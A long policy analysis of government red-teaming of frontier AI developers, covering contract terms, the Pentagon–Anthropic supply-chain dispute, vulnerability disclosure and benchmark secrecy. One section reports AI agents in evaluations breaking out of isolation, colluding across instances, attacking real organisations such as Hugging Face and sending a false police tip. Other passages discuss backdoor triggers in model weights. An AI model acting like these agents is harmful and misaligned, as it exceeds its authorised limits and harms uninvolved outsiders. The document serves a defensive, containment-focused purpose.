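A government buyer can make access a condition of the sale. The joint guidance of March 2026 recommends contracts that grant audit rights and divide responsibility for security, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. An audit right does not include permission to attack, so a red-teaming contract has to state which systems testers may attack and which methods they may use, for both the developer and its suppliers.

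Two recent proposals would strengthen contracts further. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May saw a need for firmer terms on incident reporting and each vendor's duties. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

The government also wants to buy quickly. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay" and gave them 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could take on models from several vendors, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Having several vendors helps the government bargain, but the deadline weakens its position because an official who has to buy quickly will be tempted to drop any clause that a developer's lawyers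 dispute.

Regulation is the only one of these methods likely to reach companies that neither volunteer nor sell to the government. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration in October for mandatory safety standards and independent testing. Senator Elizabeth Warren had earlier called the voluntary reviews a "free pass" for AI companies. However, a law would take longer than a contract, and its requirements might quickly go out of date.

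Contracts look most promising for a first round of exercises because the Pentagon can offer them and developers can see the terms before signing. Developers may still not trust the Pentagon with the results.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon and Anthropic's dispute over the company's limits on military use had begun when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The designations allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

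Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation, made under a law about adversaries compromising national security systems, and issued a permanent injunction against it. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

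On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or extract data, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the government did not have to show malice, but the dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

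The second designation therefore remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

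The ruling strengthens the worry that the Pentagon could use a red team's findings to justify another designation. If a red team gets an altered model into a release, its report shows that somebody could add unwanted functions to the product, which closely matches the risk described in FASCSA. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost every developer trains its own models and could send updates to them.

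Anthropic argues that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, a company that agrees to an exercise with the Pentagon is not entirely free to refuse. It might later argue that its consent to the search was not voluntary, although a court would probably be unsympathetic to a large company with its own lawyers.

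The damage to trust may be limited. Hegseth acted over a contract term, and nothing suggests that a security test played any part. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI two months after the designation, so the designation did not deter them from all government testing. But an exercise under section 4(c) would involve the Pentagon directly.

The Secretary of War could reassure developers by promising in writing not to designate a company over a weakness found in an exercise while the company is repairing it on schedule. The promise could not reasonably cover everything. For example, the Pentagon would have to be free to act if the red team found a real foreign agent inside the company.

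### When test agents reached real organisations

A company that agrees to a test also needs to know that the test will stay within its limits. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In each, AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. He thinks the true number is above 80, based on his own tally.

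These were evaluations of AI models, not red-team exercises on a supply chain. But a government red team would probably also use AI agents, and would have to keep them away from the same outsiders.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

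On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic mostly blamed operational failures and faults in the software that ran the models.

Isolation failed differently at the two companies. At OpenAI, the agents could reach one another and the outside world. In Anthropic's tests, the machines were connected to the internet because the company and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other. This can easily happen when one firm designs a test and another runs the machines, since each may assume the other has checked the connection.

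None of the outside organisations had authorised an attack. In Anthropic's case, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, so they would not have marked a real company's server as off limits. If somebody gave human testers a wrong list of addresses and told them it was a practice network, they could also attack an outsider's systems, believing they were doing nothing wrong.

AI companies took too long to notify victims. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A TechRadar article lists longer delays. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic needed to detect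 messages leaving the test. A strict deadline for notifying victims would not have helped, because the company did not know there was anything to report.

### Rules for a joint exercise

The October guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits consists of ten voluntary practices. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes them as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls placed on them.

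When a test uses many agents, it is sensible to assume that at least one will leave its bounds. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 70%, so clear instructions cannot be the only safeguard. Agents that share what they find, as OpenAI's did, could be even harder to contain.

Most of the following rules for a supply-chain exercise are adapted from the agencies' practices. The checks before the start and the 24-hour deadline are additions based on the incidents.

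- Every system on the target list has an owner who has consented in writing. Everything else is off limits, even if the red team can reach it.
- Before the exercise, somebody who did not build the test environment tries to reach the internet from inside it and to send messages between agents. The exercise cannot start until every route that is not on the approved list is closed.
- The agents' instructions say truthfully which systems are real. An agent that finds an unlisted system must stop and report it.
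- Agents receive only temporary passwords, which work only on the target systems.
- Logs and monitoring tools are kept where agents cannot alter them. Decoys outside the permitted area set off an alarm if an agent touches them.
- The control team can stop all the agents at once, and tries this before the exercise begins.
- An outsider who notices something strange can reach the control team at any hour.
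- The control team warns any organisation that may have been affected within 24 hours of suspecting it, without waiting for proof.

The agencies also advise using AI systems as red-teamers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Under that rule, AI agents could attack a copy of the developer's build system but should not work on any network connected to the electricity company's control room. Human testers can make mistakes there too, but they work more slowly and can call someone when they are unsure.

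After an incident, the control team should keep the logs and a copy of the model, cancel any passwords the agents obtained and rebuild the affected machines. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also describes replaying what the agent did before restarting, to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before work resumes. In a joint exercise, leaders of both the company and the agency should be satisfied, because the company may want its systems back to normal while the agency wants to finish the test.

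The agencies' definition of an incident excludes sabotage, which leaves a gap in the practices for supply-chain tests. If the red team plants a harmless trigger in an agent and the triggered agent emails a real hospital, the email might not count as an incident, even though it would confuse the hospital just as much as one that did. The exercise's own rules should require the same shutdown and warning whatever caused the action.

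Secrecy makes it harder to warn people affected by a test. If a red team imitating a foreign intelligence service sends an email that reaches a hospital, the agency may not want to tell the hospital why it arrived. Before the test begins, the agency and the company should agree on a short message that the control team can send without further approval. The message should include at least what happened, what to check and whom to call.

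## Confidentiality and the disclosure of findings

Some findings affect companies that took no part in the exercise. Suppose a red team testing a frontier developer finds a flaw in a small open-source library that reads data files. A specially written file makes the library run an attacker's code. Two rival developers use the same library, and so does the software firm that built the electricity company's assistant. The three volunteers who maintain the library have not heard of the exercise.

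The developer could fix its own copy in an afternoon and tell nobody, but everyone else would stay exposed until somebody found the flaw again. If it announced the flaw that afternoon, attackers would learn of it before the volunteers had written a patch.

### From discovery to publication

Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever can fix a flaw is told about it first. The standard manual is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A coordinator helps when several organisations have to act. In the United States, this is often the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which wants to publish at the same time as the finder and the supplier, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

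The table follows the invented flaw over 45 days, which is how long CERT/CC normally waits before publishing.

| Day | What happens | Who must know | Who may know | Who gains if the news stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red team finds the flaw | The head of the control team | The agency's test manager | An agency that wants to use the flaw for spying |
| 2–5 | An engineer confirms it | That engineer | The developer's lawyers | The developer, whose rivals stay exposed |
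| 6 | The control team reports it | The three volunteers | CISA, as coordinator | Anyone already using the flaw |
| 7–35 | The volunteers write a fix | Whoever reviews the fix | Firms that ship their own copies of the library | The volunteers, who avoid embarrassment |
| 36–44 | Those firms prepare updates | The firms and the cloud provider | Operators of critical systems | Firms with early notice, which can advertise that they are safe |
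| 45 | Everyone publishes | Everyone who runs the library | Anyone | The news is public |

The developer has reasons to keep quiet even though the flaw is in somebody else's code. The red team's report describes the developer's data system, which would interest rivals. It could also help someone sue the developer. If an attacker used the flaw in June, a lawyer could use the report to show that managers had known about it in March. Companies often hire security firms through their lawyers in the hope of keeping such reports out of court, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach.

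The agency mainly wants to protect its sources and methods. It may have sent the red team to this library after learning that a foreign intelligence service was studying the code. The volunteers don't need to know that, since they can check a flaw in their own code without knowing why anybody looked. But the foreign service could learn from the fix that someone else had found the same flaw.

Other users need time to make repairs, but the people best placed to warn them early have reasons to keep quiet.

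### How long a secret lasts

An embargo is an agreement not to disclose findings until a set date. Participants usually mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the labels have no legal force and work only because everyone agrees to respect them.

Several embargoes failed in the autumn of 2026. Details of PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language behind many websites, leaked in October, a day before the planned announcement. Hacktron's *October's Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw four days before disclosure and could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. In November, Calif, a research firm also involved with PHP2Shell, had to publish a Java flaw early after another leak. Oracle and the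 OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon, according to a later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that know the secret. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations and about 26% with 30. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compared the October case to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's naming system in 2008, which also required many suppliers to act together. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine the same basic code.

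Leaks also do more harm now because AI tools can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack within hours. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, has given suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A shorter deadline is easier to meet for a developer with paid engineers than for a few volunteers with other jobs.

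Even if an embargo holds, the early warning will not reach every user. On 21 October programmers fixed a flaw in Brotli, a compression library that Google created. Hacktron reported that products containing their own copies were still receiving fixes two weeks later. The Java flaw was similarly hard to trace because it was in the program that runs Java code, so tools that list an application's libraries would not find it. The electricity company may not know that it uses the invented library, so a bill of materials would help it more than an early warning.

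### The terms in the executive order

Developers who give the government early access to a model have only a thin promise of confidentiality. In section 3(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14409, Trump made this access subject to "appropriate" requirements, but he named their subjects in a single phrase and defined none of them.

| Term | What it plausibly means | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
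| Confidentiality | Officials keep the model and its documents private | Which contractors, agencies and allies may see them |
| Cybersecurity | The agency keeps the model on well-protected machines | Which standard applies, and who checks |
| Insider-risk | The agency vets and monitors people with access | Whether a tester may later join a rival developer |
| Intellectual-property protection | The agency gains no rights in the model | Who owns a tool that testers build while studying it |
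| Use | The agency uses the model only for agreed purposes | Whether the NSA may use it for intelligence work |
| Nondisclosure | Officials do not publish what they learn | How long this lasts, and whether it covers flaws in other firms' software |

The grammar leaves unclear whether "use" refers to any use of the model or only to the use of intellectual property. The White House's unpublished framework may settle this. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer that wants enforceable terms needs a contract. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority, but developers cannot prosecute violations themselves.

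These terms cover models that developers hand over before release. They don't automatically cover a joint exercise under section 4(c) of the June memorandum, in which the red team may learn far more about the company. The last row of the table would matter most in such an exercise, because a broad promise of nondisclosure could stop the agency from telling the three volunteers about their own flaw.

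### Legal shelters for shared information

Once an agency has the red team's report, a journalist or a competitor could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can refuse if the report is classified or contains business information that a company keeps private. These exemptions don't stop the agency from sharing the report with other officials, and they don't protect a copy held by a city-owned electricity company, which must follow its state's public-records law.

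Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a category that Congress created in 2002, goes further. It covers security information that a company volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security with a request for protection. Federal and state records laws don't apply to it, and strict limits govern its use in civil lawsuits. However, a report given only to the NSA would not automatically qualify, and a report required by a Pentagon contract might not count as voluntary.

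The broadest protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA). It covers defensive measures and technical information about threats, including descriptions of flaws. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main effects. Companies can share this information with each other without breaking antitrust law, and with the government without losing legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Public-records laws do not apply to what they share. Federal agencies may use it only for cyber security, apart from exceptions such as preventing a death. To be protected from lawsuits, though, a company generally has to send the information through a Homeland Security channel, which is awkward for an exercise led by the NSA.

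The Act is also temporary. It lapsed during the government shutdown in October 2025, and Congress restored it in November, but only until the end of January. On 3 February 2026, after another short lapse, Trump signed an extension to September, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive. A stopgap funding bill then extended it into December. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Senator Rand Paul has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

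As of early November, the Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

Another lapse might not stop companies from sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have little effect in practice. But that lapse lasted only weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. A full exercise on the European banking model takes more than a year, longer than any of the recent extensions. A developer's lawyers would therefore have to approve it without knowing whether the Act would still be in force when the red team reported.

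None of these laws protects a company from the consequences of the flaw itself. Customers can still sue over a breach, and regulators can investigate using their own evidence. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet, and cited SolarWinds as a warning. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security and dropped the case two years later.

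### When the finder is also a spy

If the NSA's own staff find the library flaw, the agency's two missions conflict, because it might also be able to use the flaw to break into a foreign ministry's systems. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that finds an undisclosed flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The other agencies have five business days to agree or object to the submitting agency's recommendation on whether to disclose it. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. An agency that loses the vote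 can appeal to the National Security Council. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the supplier within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews that decision after a year.

Under the charter, board members weigh four things: how much the flaw could harm the product's users, how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement, how its discovery would affect relations with companies, and how it would affect relations with other countries. For the library flaw, they would probably ask how many American companies use the library, how easily an attacker could find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix.

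The process arguably favours disclosure. Its charter makes disclosure the default, which only a demonstrable interest in using the flaw can override. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that went through its own review. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and took public credit. According to the first unclassified figures for the whole process, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had first considered in earlier years.

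The government did not publish how many flaws it kept. The percentage of flaws disclosed also counts a trivial flaw in an obscure product the same as a serious one in Windows, and doesn't show how long the NSA used a flaw before disclosing it. The standard example is EternalBlue, a tool built on a Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after someone stole the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

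Exceptions weaken the process too. An agency can bypass the board and report a flaw directly to the chair if the flaw is covered by an agreement with a foreign partner or used in a sensitive operation. In 2016 the FBI paid an outsider to unlock an attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also excludes badly configured systems, which make up much of what red teams find. Because the process is a policy rather than a law, a president can change it without Congress's approval.

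Keeping a flaw secret has probably become riskier since 2017. That year, researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws in a year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15 to 20% for the products they studied. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws to the Linux security list, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An agency that kept 20 flaws secret could expect outsiders to find about one within a year at RAND's rate, or ten if AI tools raised the rate to 50%. Foreign intelligence services can buy similar tools, so the NSA has less reason than before to think that only it knows about a flaw.

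In a joint exercise, the developer's staff also know about the flaw, so the NSA can keep it secret only if they have promised silence. The agreement should therefore allow any participant to report a flaw in another party's software to its maintainers after a wait of no more than five business days. The charter appears to exempt flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure, so the control team could also send the flaw to CISA as soon as an engineer confirmed it, without waiting for a vote. The NSA would find it hard to object in principle, since it helped write CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

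### China's reporting rule

China deals with the conflict by putting the state first. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies that supply network products there must report flaws to the industry ministry soon after they learn of them. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java library used around the world, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. This was good practice in coordinated disclosure, but China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso concluded that China's civilian intelligence ministry gets access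 to the vulnerability reports companies file with the industry ministry.

The American process covers only flaws that the government finds or obtains, whereas China's rule also covers flaws that companies find. An American researcher can tell the software's maintainers about a flaw first and never tell the government. The two systems would become more alike if American companies began reporting large numbers of unrepaired flaws to a clearinghouse whose reports intelligence officials could read.

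### Gold Eagle

Trump ordered such a clearinghouse in section 2(d) of the June order, and the White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it with CISA and the Department of War, and the order gives the NSA a consulting role. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent organisations from duplicating each other's searches of the same software, check reported flaws, decide which matter most and help distribute fixes. Participation is voluntary and creates no duty to report, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

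CISA later released software for the first part of this work. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how the software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then become cases in the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. According to CERT/CC, finders who want CISA to act have had to use a new version of that platform since 17 November. If two red teams reported the invented library flaw in the same week, Gold Eagle should spare the volunteers from dealing with it twice. That would help teams like OpenSSL's, which told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

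Cybersecurity Dive noted that the government has not named the participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) named Anthropic as an expected participant. The Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have set up rival programmes, Akrites and Athena, with backing from large technology companies. Luta Security, the firm Moussouris founded, pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its own participants.

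No agency appears to have published results. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports of flaws, but did not say how many it had received or how many of them suppliers had fixed. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported a month later that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help with deciding what to fix first. Luta Security found that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws reported by Anthropic had been patched. On that evidence, there are too few people to write and check fixes, and taking in reports faster would not add any.

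CISA is also short of staff. It has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on software flaws, announced in October that she was leaving (DiMolfetta, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026).

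The terms of secrecy are also unsettled. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) asks how long findings will stay among participants, and whether a software company may warn its own customers in the meantime. Suppose a large bank in the programme hears about the library flaw on day 36, and the electricity company, which is outside it, hears on day 45. The bank gets nine extra days to prepare. Early notice may be justified for a payment system, but it means more people know about the flaw while the electricity company is still exposed.

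Trump did not say in the order what the NSA may do with unrepaired flaws that pass through Gold Eagle. The best existing limit is in the 2015 Act, which restricts the government to using shared information mainly for cyber security. Industry groups have warned Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections, mostly meaning protection from lawsuits. But if the Act lapsed, companies would also lose much of their legal assurance that spies would not use their reports.

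### Why a flaw in model weights is different

Everything described so far assumes that somebody can write a patch. A patch for the library changes a few lines of code, anyone can install it, and the library otherwise works as before. Once enough people have installed it, publishing the details does little harm.

Retraining a model to remove a backdoor, or going back to an older copy, may change how the model answers ordinary questions, so a hospital using it would have to test the replacement before relying on it. Customers who fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat that work.

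If the electricity company uses the base model through the developer's service, the developer can replace it overnight for everyone without announcing anything first, which is quicker than a software patch. If the weights are open, the developer cannot recall them, and people may have made thousands of altered copies under other names. Publishing a checksum of the bad file would identify exact copies but not fine-tuned ones, because changing the weights changes the checksum.

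Whether to publish the trigger is harder to decide. Keeping it secret protects users from everyone except whoever planted the backdoor, who already knows it. A firm could block the trigger with a filter while it waited for a new model, but the filter would reveal the trigger to anyone who examined it. Engineers could store a scrambled version of the phrase, as websites do with passwords, so that the filter recognised the exact phrase without containing it. This would fail if slightly different wording also set off the backdoor, as it sometimes does.

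It may also be unclear whom to tell. If a red team finds poisoned pages on the public web, any developer that collected those pages could have a problem, and no single supplier can fix it. The law is also unclear about which findings CISA may handle. CISA may coordinate the disclosure of a "security vulnerability", which its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* defines as an attribute that could help someone defeat a security control. A backdoor that makes a model ignore its access rules probably fits this definition, but one that makes the assistant send repair crews to the wrong street may not, because it doesn't defeat any security control.

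A workable procedure for models would need to notify the developer first, then customers that use the model in high-risk settings, then everyone who has fine-tuned it, and finally the public, once most of these users had switched to another model. CISA could then publish the names of affected models but withhold the trigger for longer. Mayer Brown asks whether suppliers may warn their customers. The procedure would need to explicitly allow this, since customers have to know why they should switch models.

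### The classified benchmark

Secrecy about flaws normally ends once they are fixed, but secrecy about the benchmark that decides which models count as "covered frontier models" has no such end date. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. She adds that the public cannot use freedom of information requests to see the criteria or the results, and that even a developer may not learn how its model scored if its staff lack security clearances. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts can review the records.

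She is a little too pessimistic about Congress. The intelligence committees can demand the benchmark even when it is classified, and their members have a legal right to information about intelligence activities. But a test of commercial software may not count as an intelligence activity, and most members of Congress don't sit on those committees. GAO has auditors with clearances, though intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

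The main argument for secrecy, which Hickok herself gives, is that publishing the benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models on the published questions. The argument is even stronger for tests of backdoor detection, because if a separate score for each planting method were published, attackers would know which one to use.

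These arguments justify hiding the questions and the detailed results, but not how many models the NSA has tested, how many it has designated, who made each decision or how a developer can appeal. An adversary couldn't use that information.

The first is a delayed summary. An agency could publish its findings a year after an exercise, or once the companies had made repairs. This works well for the library flaw, which is harmless to discuss once most users have updated, but poorly for a detection method that inspectors still use, because a weakness in the method is just as useful to an attacker a year later. The NSA could publish old benchmark questions when it replaced them, as examination boards do, unless a question relied on an unfixed flaw.

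The agency can publish aggregate statistics sooner, but they don't conceal individual results if the group is small. Suppose three developers each defend three targets, and the agency announces that red teams reached seven of the nine. A developer that lost one target knows that its two rivals lost all six of theirs. Even if the agency said only "more than half", that developer could work out that its rivals lost at least four of six. The agency would do better to combine several years of results or wait until about ten companies had taken part. The Bank of England can publish yearly totals for its tests because a single edition covers 13 tests. US nuclear regulators also report on mock attacks at power stations but withhold the details.

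Cleared inspectors can see everything, including a weakness that has not been fixed. A small team from GAO could rerun part of the benchmark on a few models, check that the NSA had applied the same threshold to each company, and publish a short opinion. This would address the fear that officials might use a secret label to punish a developer they disliked. The public would have to trust the inspectors instead of the NSA, which is an improvement only if the NSA cannot choose or dismiss them. Huawei's oversight board in Britain went further by publishing its full analysis, but that analysis covered one supplier's engineering and did not reveal the limits of the government's detectors.

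An inspector would also need to know that nobody had changed the benchmark after seeing a score. The NSA could publish a checksum of the questions and the threshold before each round of tests. Outsiders could not recover the contents from it, but an inspector could use it two years later to confirm that she had the same file the NSA had used.

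## Getting weaknesses repaired

After the invented exercise, in which a red team got four marked records into a training set, the developer could close the labeller's account that the team had used. That would take a minute, but the next dishonest labeller could do the same thing. The underlying causes were that one account could submit too many records and that an analyst had dismissed an alarm. To fix them, the contractor would have to change its software and somebody would have to pay for better monitoring.

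A repair plan like those European banks must write would list these causes, but a plan can go unread for years. Five American programmes show what can happen after a red team reports its findings.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97 in June 1997, without warning most of the people being tested. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes how an NSA red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team only simulated attacks on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities, but it broke into real Defense Department networks with equipment and tools that anyone could get. Keith Abernethy, who was in charge of choosing the team's targets, later said, "We had the Blue Team on the run by the third day". He added that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have used.

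Declassified records show that the exercise also included physical attacks. Participants playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea, and in the script, attackers took four civilians hostage at satellite tracking stations.

Some of the most important findings were about organisation. A Marine general observed that it was hard to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, so it was hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. The small Joint Staff cell that handled major cyber incidents could not keep up in a crisis. Real intruders exposed the same problem a few months later, in an incident the Pentagon named Solar Sunrise.

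In December 1998 the Pentagon created the Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense, which reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Its successors became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force's creation, but Solar Sunrise probably deserves some of the credit, because a real break-in is harder to dismiss than a staged one. Creating a command did not itself repair the network, and the documents Martelle describes show little about which of the red team's routes anyone closed.

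IFP calls the exercise "exemplary" and used it as a loose model for its proposed AI pilot. It is a good model for AI systems that the Pentagon runs itself, since the Deputy Secretary could create a task force because the Pentagon commanded the networks and paid for them. A frontier developer is more like the power companies in the exercise, whose systems the red team didn't really attack and whose managers didn't take orders from the Pentagon. That half of the exercise led to another voluntary programme. Officials briefed a presidential commission on infrastructure about the results, and in May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with companies.

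Secrecy also limited what companies could learn. Michael Sare, who led the red team, and Abernethy spent years pressing the government to declassify the records so that others could study them. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Vault Project Postings* show that the Archive posted the exercise's final observation report in February 2021, more than 23 years after the exercise.

### The Pentagon's standing red teams

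The Pentagon now has permanent red teams and detailed rules for using them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the NSA certifies a team after judging how well it imitates adversaries and how safely it works. Cyber Command then accredits the team to operate across military networks. A team can test a system the department is buying, assess a live network with only a few trusted people aware of the assessment, or play the enemy in a military exercise.

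After the test, the organisation has to write a plan for how and when it will correct the weaknesses found. A senior security officer tracks the repairs, and Cyber Command helps follow each weakness until it is resolved. The rules let the organisation set its own deadlines and don't set a penalty for missing them.

The Pentagon wrote these rules partly in response to its inspector general. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined whether the department had corrected problems from a 2013 audit, and found that commands and agencies still did not consistently repair the weaknesses red teams had discovered.

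In June 2026, DoD OIG still listed four of the 2020 recommendations as open. One is for the head of Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, to fix its most dangerous weaknesses immediately and put any that it can't fix yet into an approved plan. The other three are for the Secretary of Defense to have someone work out how many red teams the department needs and what training and tools they should have. Southern Command may have fixed its weaknesses without satisfying the auditors, so the open recommendation doesn't prove that they remain. But six years is a long time to settle even the paperwork in an organisation whose leaders can give orders, so authority over a network evidently isn't enough to get it repaired.

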